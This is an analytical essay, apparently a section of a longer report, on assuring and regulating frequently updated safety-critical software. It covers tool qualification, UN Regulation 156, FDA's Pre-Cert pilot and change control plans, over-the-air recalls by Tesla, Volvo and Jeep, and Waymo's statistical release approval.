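Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its task. It is needed because a compiler can introduce a fault into a correct program, and a test tool can miss an existing one. Suppose the simulator in the valve example leaves out a short communication delay and reports 1.9 seconds when the true figure is 2.1. A human reviewer might overlook this in one release and notice it in the next, but the simulator will repeat the error every time.

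According to Zeller, a tool must be qualified if people don't review its results, as with a compiler. Qualification differs between industries, companies and even projects, so a team can't rely on one general procedure. Zeller therefore proposes making a certification engineer responsible for keeping the tools and their documents compliant.

Engineers can test a tool by giving it programs with known faults and counting how many it finds. They can also establish the limits within which its results are reliable. Nouri did this for street scenes that a computer reconstructs from camera recordings, which engineers could use to test a car's perception. When the virtual camera moved 10 metres along the road from the original viewpoint, an object detector's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects it finds) stayed above 80%. When the camera moved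 3 metres sideways, some measures fell below 60%. Such scenes would therefore be more reliable for testing how a car brakes in its lane than how it swerves.

Qualification becomes harder if the tools change often, because a safety team that has qualified one version of an analyser needs some assurance that the next version hasn't stopped detecting a type of fault. Frequent updates do help security, and Anisetti and colleagues count it as an advantage that their framework keeps updating its checks as new threats appear.

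Language models are especially hard to qualify because their output can vary even when nobody has changed them. Under Zeller's rule, a team that reviews all of a model's output may not need to qualify the model. But an expert reviewing a draft hazard analysis has to look for missing hazards as well as wrong ones, which could take nearly as long as writing the analysis. A quicker review would save more labour but weaken the reason for leaving the model unqualified.

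### Does automation shorten assurance?

None of these demonstrations compared how long a safety assessment takes with and without automation. Automation probably saves some labour, since computers are good at checking version numbers and copying test results. Whether releases reach users sooner also depends on how much work is left for people and how many releases they have to review.

In the earlier example, an assessment took six weeks and a release came every three weeks, so one team could assess half the releases. If half of the six weeks goes on collecting evidence and checking links, and automation removes all of that work, an assessment takes three weeks and the queue disappears. But a fast pipeline also makes it easier to produce releases. If the developers then release every week, the team can assess only a third of the releases, a smaller share than before automation.

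Pipelines can also create review work. If each of the 131 vulnerabilities in the cloud trial took ten minutes to investigate, one nine-minute run would create about 22 hours of work. Later reviews should be shorter, since many of the findings would presumably be repeats. But an updated check could produce a new batch of findings even if the developers had changed nothing.

Proponents reply that automation gives reviewers more time for judgement. Murugesan and colleagues argue that relieving people of repetitive tasks leads to better decisions about safety cases, and DARPA's complaint about superficial evaluations supports this. The argument is good because an assessor who spends three weeks confirming that 40 claims cite the right tests has less time to consider whether another claim is missing. The main danger is that people will trust automatic checks too much, as Vöst and Wagner warned.

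Researchers could test this by planting clerical errors and reasoning errors in several safety cases and giving half the evaluators automatic tools. If the proponents are right, the evaluators with tools should find more errors of both kinds.

The benefit also depends on what a company does with the time it saves. In the example, automation leaves the assessors three weeks to think about each of 17 releases a year. If the company moves to weekly releases and expects the same team to assess them all, they have one week for each.

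## Rules for approving software that will keep changing

A regulator can reduce the number of releases it must decide on by changing what it approves. Regulators of cars and medical devices have tried three approaches: approving each changed product, approving the process a maker uses to update its products, and approving a defined range of future changes. The evidence is mostly legal texts and guidance, which set out what makers must do, plus one regulator's report on its own trial. These sources cannot show how many faulty updates are released under these approaches.

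Traditionally, regulators approve each changed product. Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA requires a new submission before a maker significantly changes a device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. The maker first judges whether a change is significant, so some updates reach patients without outside review even under this approach.

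In the earlier example of six-week assessments and 17 releases a year, one team could keep up if only four releases were significant, because reviewing those four would take 24 weeks. This design suits products that rarely change in important ways, but it is awkward for AI devices, which makers may want to retrain several times a year.

### An audited update process for cars

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval for cars. An authority checks a representative vehicle against separate regulations on parts such as brakes, steering and lamps, and the maker may then sell others of the same type. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, extends this system to cars whose software the maker can change after sale. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the VCA, explains that the regulation needs a very different approach from conventional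 vehicle regulations, because the authority audits a management system and interviews the people involved. In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new approvals of vehicles whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2026 to most new vehicles of that kind.

The maker needs two approvals. The first is a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it follows to prepare and deliver updates. The maker must show that it can identify every software version in an approved system, find out which other systems depend on the one it is updating, and check that the update is compatible with the cars that will receive it. It also needs a procedure for determining whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. The certificate lasts up to three years, so at 17 releases a year, one audit could cover about 51 releases.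 The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate.

The second approval is for the vehicle type. The authority or its test laboratory tests a vehicle to check that the maker has put its documented measures into practice.

The maker can keep track of which software an approval covers by giving that software an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of a regulation. R79SWIN, for example, refers to all the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation 79, on steering, even if that software runs on several computers. Inspectors can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The maker keeps a register of the software versions behind each identifier, with data such as checksums for detecting alterations. The identifier has to change only if a modification leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same R79SWIN may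 run different versions of the steering software.

The original regulation made these identifiers optional. The UN's vehicle forum has since adopted an amended version. According to a working paper summarised in *UN R156*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, the amended version requires an identifier for every approval that a maker assesses when updating cars already on the road, unless the maker plans no updates for the approved system.

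The regulation legally requires the maker to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether the update affects their requirements or any parameter of the approval. The maker must also record whether it asked for approval, how and under what conditions a car can install the update, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. This is roughly the information a change impact analysis produces.

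ISO 24089 is an international standard for engineering software updates in road vehicles. VCA calls it the closest standard to Regulation 156. UL, a certification firm, says it sets requirements for both the organisation and the individual project. A carmaker can use the standard to organise its evidence but still needs the audit under Regulation 156.

### When a camera update needs a new approval

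Car lamps show how hard it can be to tell whether an update matters. Matha (2026) points out in *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights* that a change to a camera's perception software could affect when the car switches on its high beam, which UN Regulation 48 covers. Software that compensates for the suspension can also affect where the low beam points.

Suppose a maker updates the camera software to recognise cyclists better. By following its procedure, the maker should find that the high beam uses the same camera. The engineers then check whether the lamps still meet Regulation 48 and whether the original test results still cover the car. If both are true, the maker records its reasons and releases the update, and the car keeps its R48SWIN.

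If the old results no longer cover the updated car, the maker has to go back to the authority. The authority may accept that the car still complies, or it may require a further test report before it extends the approval. An extended approval gets a new R48SWIN. Some changes are too large for an extension and need a new approval. The regulation on the affected part, here the one on lamps, sets the threshold. Regulation 156 only provides the procedure for noticing that an update may have crossed it.

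In Matha's account, the maker finishes its own assessment and then asks the test house for lamps whether the certificate needs updating. This gives an outsider a chance to disagree, but only if the maker has noticed the link between the camera and the lamps. This requires traceability among carmakers' departments and their suppliers, which Matha calls a totally new way of working.

The regulation also requires a car to restore the previous software, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This protects against a broken installation but not against a mistake in the new software, because an update that installs correctly doesn't trigger the safeguard.

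### American carmakers certify themselves

In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The maker certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards and can send out software updates on the same basis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some cars, investigates complaints and can order a recall. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and offer a free remedy, which may be an over-the-air update.

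Makers don't have to wait for approval under this system, so they can fix a dangerous fault as soon as the fix is ready. The drawback is that NHTSA often learns of a fault from cars already on the road. Countries with type approval can order recalls too, so Regulation 156 adds a check before release and leaves the later one in place. Judging whether the extra check prevents enough accidents to justify the delay requires empirical evidence, which the legal texts don't provide.

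### FDA's attempt to precertify companies

The FDA tried to take process approval further than the car regulators had. In its Software Precertification pilot, launched in 2017, it explored whether it could judge a company's general ability to make safe medical software and then review the company's individual products more lightly. Al-Faruque (2022) wrote in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that approval would depend on how much regulators trusted the maker.

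The plan had four parts, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*. FDA would appraise the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", decide whether a given product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and then monitor the product's performance in use.

Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. The number was low partly because a federal paperwork law requires an agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more organisations for the same information.

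FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two kinds of test. In the first, FDA staff went back to submissions they had already reviewed and considered whether a summary of a company appraisal could replace some of the software documents. Either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report could work. Mid-length summaries were the least useful because they raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal themselves found them especially hard to use.

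In the second test, FDA planned to review new products in the normal way and compare the result with a mock application based on the company's appraisal. It limited this test to the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only nine companies took part, so few suitable products came up, and FDA concluded that the test was not the best method for the pilot.

FDA learned more from the appraisals themselves. It collected 250 performance indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, regression testing, releases and rollbacks. Indicators showing that a process worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone. But FDA hadn't set the criteria in advance, because it didn't want to constrain the early appraisals, and the results weren't specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

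FDA concluded that the scheme was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. It couldn't make participants supply more information than the law already required. Approving a new kind of device through the De Novo pathway also creates rules that apply to every later equivalent device, so FDA couldn't confine rules written for a precertified company's product to precertified companies. It asked for new legislation. Al-Faruque reports that one expert, who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority, felt vindicated.

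Apart from the legal problems, the report gives a substantive reason for doubt. FDA found that a company appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that it needed more work before it could name even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A new law would not have changed this, because a company with excellent habits can still make a product that misreads heart rhythms in some patients.

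The pilot also stated as a premise that consistent, rigorous processes result in safe and effective software, which was the claim it most needed to test. Nine volunteer companies could not provide a good test of it, and the report doesn't compare the safety of products from highly and poorly appraised companies. The premise is plausible, but the strength of the relationship matters a great deal if regulators are to review products less because of it.

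### A plan for changes that haven't happened yet

In December 2022, three months after the report, Congress gave FDA explicit authority for a narrower idea, the predetermined change control plan. The plan describes changes that a maker may later make to a device without a new application, once FDA has approved the plan. The maker submits it with the device, and FDA reviews both together.

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers devices that use AI. A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans, and FDA recommends keeping their number small. The modification protocol describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and asks the maker to show which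 part of the protocol covers each planned change. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company makes software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans of adults. Its plan allows retraining on scans from more hospitals and scanner types. The protocol requires a test on scans that include 200 confirmed bleeds. The new version must find at least 92% of the bleeds overall and at least 88% in each age group, and must raise false alarms on no more than 10% of scans without bleeding. The company later considers three changes, all of which meet the false-alarm limit.

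| Change | Test result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on scans from two new scanner models | Finds 95% of bleeds, and at least 90% in each age group | Release it under the plan |
| Retrain on scans from ten more hospitals | Finds 96% overall, but 84% in patients over 80 | Keep the old version |
| Extend the software to children | Finds 97% of bleeds in children | Apply to FDA, since the intended use has changed |

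The change for children has the best result but falls outside the plan. FDA judged the original software for adults and hasn't considered whether the test suits children or what harm a missed bleed would do to them. The plan allows the kind of change made for the hospital, but this one fails the protocol. The company can't get round this by choosing an easier set of scans, because departing from the plan also requires a new submission (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices*, 2025).

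A fixed limit can still let a worse version through by chance. If a retrained version really finds only 90% of bleeds, it has about a one in five chance of finding 184 or more of the 200, which is enough to pass the overall limit. If the company trains five such versions and tests each on a fresh set of 200 bleeds, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. FDA can guard against this when it reviews the plan, for instance by asking for a larger test or by limiting the number of attempts, which matters more as retraining gets cheaper.

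This design seems more promising than precertification because it ties approval to measurable properties of a particular product. But a plan doesn't cover unplanned fixes for new kinds of faults, so those fixes still need a submission unless they are too small to require one.

Healthcare Dive reports that FDA has authorised these plans through 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval, the pathway for the riskiest devices. This shows that the plans are legally workable at every level of review, but not that they are common. Even a count of devices with plans would be a weak measure of success, since a maker may obtain a plan and never use it. It would be more useful to know how many updates makers have released under their plans, how many candidate updates failed the protocol, and how long the same changes would have taken by ordinary submission.

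### Predetermined changes in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, however, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

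The two rules differ in who examines the plan. FDA staff review a change control plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, providers of most hiring and credit systems assess their own conformity, so a company can write down its future changes and approve them itself. If a medical device needs an outside body's approval, that body would normally review the planned changes. The Act doesn't prescribe FDA's three-part format, so the quality of a plan may depend heavily on technical standards and on the people who check it.

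As adopted, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists directly, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The rule is too new to have produced much evidence about how predetermined changes work in practice.

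### Good paperwork and bad updates

The most serious worry about process approval is that a maker can have an excellent procedure and still release a dangerous update. Under Regulation 156, the maker confirms that an update has passed its tests. If the engineers overlook the link between the camera and the high beam, their records will be wrong even though they are complete and correctly filed. *Software updates*, from the Dutch approval authority RDW, describes a similar division of roles in vehicle cybersecurity, in which the manufacturer is responsible and RDW checks whether it takes up that responsibility.

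One reply is to audit results as well as procedures. FDA's experience with performance indicators supports this. An auditor who sees that a company has rolled back six of its last ten updates learns something that she couldn't learn from its manuals. But indicators can also change behaviour for the worse, because a company that knows FDA counts rollbacks has a reason to leave a doubtful update in place.

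Regulators also keep product reviews where they matter most. Type approval still covers brakes, steering and lamps, and FDA concluded that it would still need to examine clinical performance directly. In principle this is the best answer, because regulators then rely on the maker's process only for what the product review leaves out. But for cars, an update gets a product review only if the maker's process correctly identifies it as relevant, so the review is weakest when that process fails.

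The threat of losing the certificate gives makers a reason to be careful, but it may be hard to carry out against a large carmaker, and existing vehicle approvals stay valid if the certificate merely expires. Responsibility can also be split between two authorities. GlobalAutoRegs lists a German proposal that the same authority issue both the certificate and the type approval. It was prompted by a case in which different authorities had issued them, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Industry associations object that a maker dealing with several authorities would need several approvals of one management system, and a UN working group discussed the matter in September 2026 without consensus, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany has the better argument on safety, because an authority that approves a car partly because of the maker's update process should be able to examine that process.

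Reviewing every product can also fail, because an assessor can miss the same hidden dependency as the maker. The two designs should be compared by their error rates, and authorities could measure the rate for makers' own judgements fairly cheaply. Regulation 156 already lets authorities inspect a maker's records at any time, though it sets no minimum number of updates to examine. They could pick updates at random from those that makers had recorded as having no effect on an approval, and have independent engineers repeat the analysis. If 60 checks found no mistake, the authority could be about 95% confident that makers misjudged fewer than one in 20 of these updates. A maker with 17 releases a year would take more than three years to produce 60 updates, so the authority would have to combine updates from several makers or vehicle types.

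## What over-the-air updates have done on the road

The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes carmakers' recall reports, which include the number of cars affected, the dates and any known injuries. These reports, along with NHTSA's investigations and the crash records of driverless taxis, are good evidence of how updates perform in ordinary traffic.

### Sending an update and taking it back

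According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026), an advanced car may have more than 100 control units, though carmakers are moving functions onto fewer, more central computers. An update may therefore have to change several units together.

The carmaker signs the update so that the car can check who sent it. The car downloads it in the background and usually installs it while parked, often after the owner agrees. Many cars write the new version into spare memory and keep the old one, which they return to if the new version doesn't start properly. UN Regulation 156 requires this kind of safeguard for failed installations.

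A careful maker also stages the rollout, sending the update to a few cars first. Suppose an update goes to 1% of a fleet of 100,000 cars in the first week, has reached 10% at the start of the second, and goes to the rest from the third. It contains a fault that shows up in one car in 10,000 each day. The first 1,000 cars produce an average of 0.7 incidents in a week, so there is about an even chance that no incidents occur. In the second week, 10,000 cars produce about seven. If the maker realises within days that these reports describe one fault, it can withhold the update from the other 90,000 cars.

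Makers watch for faults through error codes, complaints and repair records. Nouri and colleagues add data loggers with triggers, which save a recording when something unusual happens. Once a maker finds a fault, it can stop the rollout, send the old version or a corrected one, or change a setting on its own servers.

Correcting or reversing an update remotely doesn't help a driver whose brakes have just failed. Even if the maker detected the failure and sent a correction within ten seconds, a car going 50 km/h would have travelled about 140 metres by then, and it couldn't safely replace its brake software while moving. Reversing the update protects other cars and later journeys, but it can also bring back a problem that the update had fixed.

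### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is still responsible and must be ready to intervene. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with automatic steering switched on. The agency later concluded that the system might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

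Tesla did not agree with that analysis, but on 5 December 2023 it decided to recall 2,031,220 cars to settle the matter, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The update made visual warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

The investigation had taken 844 days, and Tesla planned to start sending the update seven days after its decision. Wireless delivery probably saved many garage visits, but it could shorten only the last step. Most of the delay came from collecting evidence and arguing about whether a defect existed.

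Tesla had found nine warranty claims that might relate to the defect. NHTSA analysed crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Driver inattention doesn't usually lead to a warranty claim, so a maker that relied on those claims would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and mentions worrying results from the agency's tests of updated cars. The crash count is hard to interpret because about 1.8 million cars had the update by the end of March and the document gives no crash rate from before the recall. A clearer weakness is that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, since the drivers most likely to misuse the system were presumably among the least likely to choose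 extra supervision.

NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent other updates that seemed to address the same problems without including them in the recall. If a maker fixes a safety problem in a routine update, its recall filings may not mention the problem, which limits their value as evidence.

Other investigations have ended after Tesla changed its software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature for moving the car remotely after updates improved how the car detects obstacles and recognises a blocked camera. Quartz (2026) reports that the agency closed another investigation, into steering failures in about 376,000 cars, after a recall. The recall's software update reduced voltage irregularities and mechanical stress that were damaging parts of a circuit board, so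 software can sometimes compensate for weak hardware.

A closed investigation is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents, because NHTSA can also close one when it finds little danger. It did so in July 2026 with a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). In March 2026, by contrast, NHTSA expanded its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, to about 3.2 million vehicles and moved it to the stage that typically comes before a recall.

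### A camera repair that disabled the brakes

In 2025, Volvo recalled 413,151 cars in the United States because the rear-view camera might show no picture when the driver reversed. The over-the-air repair introduced a much more dangerous fault in some plug-in hybrids and electric cars.

These cars have a driving mode in which they slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) states that the brakes might not work at all when a driver pressed the pedal after coasting downhill in this mode for at least 100 seconds without braking. According to the revised report that Volvo filed twelve days later, an incorrect software change had prevented the brakes from building up pressure, and drivers got no warning.

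| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 0 | Volvo releases the faulty brake software |
| 13 May | 18 | Volvo receives the first report of the symptom |
| 11 June | 47 | Engineers reproduce the fault |
| 12 June | 48 | Volvo issues a safety notice for owners |
| 16 June | 52 | Volvo launches a recall with corrected software |
| 15 July | 81 | About 1,000 of the 11,469 affected cars still lack the correction |

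Volvo knew of three related accidents and no injuries. NHTSA called one incident, captured on video, serious. Finding the fault took almost seven weeks, but Volvo acted quickly once engineers had reproduced it. In the staged rollout described above, every car would have started receiving the update by day 14, four days before the first report. Staging works only if the early stages last longer than the maker needs to notice and understand a fault. A maker that releases every three weeks would have sent out two more versions before day 47.

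Volvo did not explain in its filings why a camera repair changed the brakes. Most likely, the company sent the repair in the same package as a separate change to the brakes. A later camera recall lists the affected component as a "Total Upgrade" of the software, which suggests that Volvo updates many parts of the car together. If so, even a perfect change impact analysis of the camera repair would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the brake change.

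Ordinary brake tests could have missed it too. A tester who coasted for 30 seconds and then pressed the pedal would have stopped normally. Volvo's engineers could reproduce the failure, so a suitable test was possible, but they apparently thought of it only after customers described the symptom.

Volvo also had some trouble establishing which cars were affected. It reported 14,014 in its first filing and 11,469 in the revised one. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a maker with complete records of each car's software should be able to count the affected cars almost immediately.

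The camera repair was inadequate as well. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) lists 381,641 cars, or 92%, as repaired by the end of 2025, but that figure only measures how many cars received the update. After new complaints and an investigation from July to December, Volvo replaced the recall with another covering the same number of cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026) specifies that cars repaired under the old recall need the new software too. Volvo Cars (2025) announced in a notice to dealers, revised in February 2026, that the final version was available.

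### Jeeps that lost power, and Rivian's blank screens

Some Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids lost power while driving after an update in October 2025. According to The Drive, the update was meant for the telematics system, which handles the vehicle's wireless connection. It could leave communication incomplete between that system and the computer that controls the hybrid drive, and the computer might then restart while the vehicle was moving, cutting power without warning.

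Jeep's maker, FCA, received its first reports on 10 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The company opened an investigation on 14 October, and NHTSA called that day to tell it about more than 200 complaints. On 16 October, FCA decided that 24,238 vehicles had a safety defect. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

By the time FCA filed its report on 17 October, it had prevented further power losses by changing a policy on its servers, but it did not yet have a permanent repair. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* still lists the remedy as under development in an entry that mentions letters sent to owners on 20 November. The case is fairly good evidence for remote correction, since a server change within a week is much faster than calling 24,000 vehicles into garages. It also shows that the components were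 not separated well enough, because a fault in a communications unit should not be able to restart the computer that drives the wheels.

FCA found its fault in days and Volvo took weeks, but the Volvo fault was harder to detect. A driver whose Jeep stops on the way to work complains the same day. The Volvo fault occurred only on a long hill, in a particular driving mode, when the driver didn't touch the brake. The difference in time therefore doesn't show that FCA monitored its vehicles better. A rare failure can take much longer to find than a common one, even when it is more dangerous.

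Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and vans, had a less dangerous failure in November 2023. An employee sent out the wrong build of an update, with the wrong security certificates, and the infotainment screens of some vehicles stopped working, though the vehicles could still be driven. Rivian cancelled the rollout, and its head of software said on Reddit that the company had tested the correct build. The test results therefore applied to a version that these customers never received. A delivery pipeline that rechecks version labels just before release should prevent this mistake.

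These cases aren't enough to calculate how often updates go wrong, because nobody has to report an update that works. Recall filings also leave out faults that drivers don't notice or don't connect with an update, so the count of failures is probably too low.

### How many cars receive the correction

Makers tell NHTSA every quarter how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. The table gives each recall's completion rate at the end of a quarter, a few weeks or months after the maker began notifying owners. It compares the over-the-air recalls with a recall of 91,787 Jeep Grand Cherokees for a software fault that could cut drive power (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 25V576*, 2026). Dealers install the correction for that fault, according to Autosofttoday's *Loss of Drive Power*.

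| Recall | How owners get the software | Days after notification began | Vehicles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Over the air | 50 | 89.7% |
| Volvo brakes | Over the air | 77 | 96.7% |
| Volvo camera, original repair | Over the air | 95 | 88.5% |
| Jeep Grand Cherokee drive power | At a dealer | 78 | 57.0% |

The Volvo brake recall and the Grand Cherokee recall are the best pair to compare, because the intervals are almost equal and both faults could leave a driver in danger. Wireless delivery led by about 40 percentage points. Some of that lead has other explanations, since Volvo had begun distributing its correction a month before the official notifications and advised owners not to drive until they had installed it. Four recalls are far too few to represent the industry. But the advantage is large and has an obvious cause, since downloading an update takes less effort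 than visiting a dealer.

The last few owners are still hard to reach with over-the-air updates. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives a completion rate of 98.8% for the Autopilot recall at the end of 2025, which left 23,728 cars without the update two years after Tesla began sending it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) shows that 82 cars still lacked the Volvo brake update in March 2026. A maker therefore has to support several versions on the road at once, and a safety case for the newest version does not cover the cars that never installed it.

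### How Waymo approves a release

A company that runs driverless taxis has much more control over its fleet than a carmaker has over its customers' cars. It owns the vehicles, records what they do, and can take them off the road without needing anyone else to act. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published several papers on how it decides whether a software version is safe enough.

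*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo's engineers test a release candidate, a version of the software that might go into service. They run it through simulated situations that could lead to a crash in the conditions where the cars will drive. For each situation, they estimate whether the car would collide and whether someone would be seriously injured, then compare the totals with limits set in advance. Before driverless service starts, they also compare simulated results with runs of the same software on a test track to check whether the simulator is realistic.

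The collision tests are only part of the decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats approval as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment. Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria for this assessment, according to its text in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (Waymo, 2025). They cover whether the software meets its stated requirements, performs well where it will drive and reduces known risks, and whether the company's monitoring can catch new ones. Waymo applies the review to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new cities and vehicles.

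This is close to continuous assurance as Zeller and others imagined it, with fixed criteria, a new decision for each important change, and a safety case that includes the results. The main difference from certification is that Waymo sets the criteria and judges its own software against them. Outsiders can criticise the published criteria, but they would need the test results to check whether a particular release met them.

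Some of the criteria depend on safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a safety claim still holds. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) classifies dangerous behaviour partly by how severe the outcome could be and by whether the car created the danger or had to respond to somebody else. After release, Waymo checks whether its cars still achieve the figures on which it based its approval, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

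In an invented example, a safety case claims that the cars leave cyclists enough room, and the company counts how often a car passes within one metre of a cyclist. The old version did so once every 10,000 miles, or about 400 times a week across a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Chance alone would rarely move the weekly count by more than 40. If the count reached 480 in the first week of a new version, the company would have good reason to investigate, probably before anyone was hurt.

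It is hard to choose indicators that also cover unfamiliar failures. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. The company said there had been no collisions or injuries, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem. A count of cars entering closed roads would have revealed it, but only if someone had already thought to track that.

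A taxi company can respond to such a failure without new software. Waymo stopped using freeways and kept its city service running, at more than half a million rides a week. Restricting where the cars drive is often a better emergency measure than restoring an old software version, which may have the same weakness. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix, even though Waymo can update its entire fleet remotely.

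### What 270 million miles can show about a new version

Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company found 82% fewer in its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, as reported by Harvey (2025) in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The two percentages are hard to compare directly because they cover different outcomes and periods.

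The result still depends on the comparison group. Nouri and colleagues point out that a standard of fewer crashes than human drivers does not specify how many fewer, or which drivers. They also mention the objection that an automated car could reduce total crashes while shifting some of the risk to other road users, such as pedestrians. Waymo has made its figures easier to check by publishing the data. It also explains changes to the data and methods in its release notes and links to older versions (Waymo, 2025), so critics can check whether a better result came from safer driving or a new calculation.

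The harder problem for continuous assurance is that many software versions drove these miles. A version that Waymo released yesterday has driven almost none of them.

Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial, and assume that n trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

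(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

We can apply this to fatal crashes by treating each mile as a trial. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The table uses the imaginary fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new software version every three weeks.

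| Miles without a fatal crash | How long the fleet needs | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 week | 75 |
| 12 million | 3 weeks, the life of one version | 25 |
| 300 million | 75 weeks, or 25 versions | 1 |

A version that the company replaces after three weeks without a fatal crash could still have a fatal crash rate 25 times as high as that of human drivers. The actual rate is probably much lower, but that version's miles alone can't show this. The evidence is also somewhat weaker than the table suggests because the miles aren't fully independent. One snowstorm or map error can affect hundreds of cars at once.

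Companies can get around this only by arguing that the new version resembles the old ones. Suppose the earlier versions drove 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and engineers can show that the latest change could at most double the risk. The upper bound is then 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles instead of 25. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the claim that the risk could at most double, which has to rest on change impact analysis, simulation and tests, including whatever tests the engineers decided not to rerun.

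The Volvo case shows how badly such an argument can fail. Some of the affected cars were from the 2020 model year and had braked normally for years. That experience became irrelevant once the company changed the brake software in a way that affected braking after 100 seconds on a hill.

Fleet averages can also hide a bad version. Suppose 20 versions each drove the same number of miles, and 19 of them had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If the other version had three times as many crashes as each of those 19, the fleet average would still be 80% below the human rate, a change that readers of the published figure would hardly notice. A company could find the bad version by breaking the data down by release, but chance would affect each release's crash rate more because it would be based on fewer crashes.

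Published data arrive too late to protect passengers from a faulty version. Waymo's release of 16 September 2025 covered data only up to the end of June, 11 weeks earlier. With a new version every three weeks, the company would have replaced the software at least three times before outsiders saw how it had performed. Safety performance indicators, such as rates of close passes and hard braking, can partly make up for this delay because these events are much more common than injuries. Their value depends on whether a change in these events predicts a change in crashes, and a company needs years of data to establish that.

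### Comparing frequent updates with slow ones

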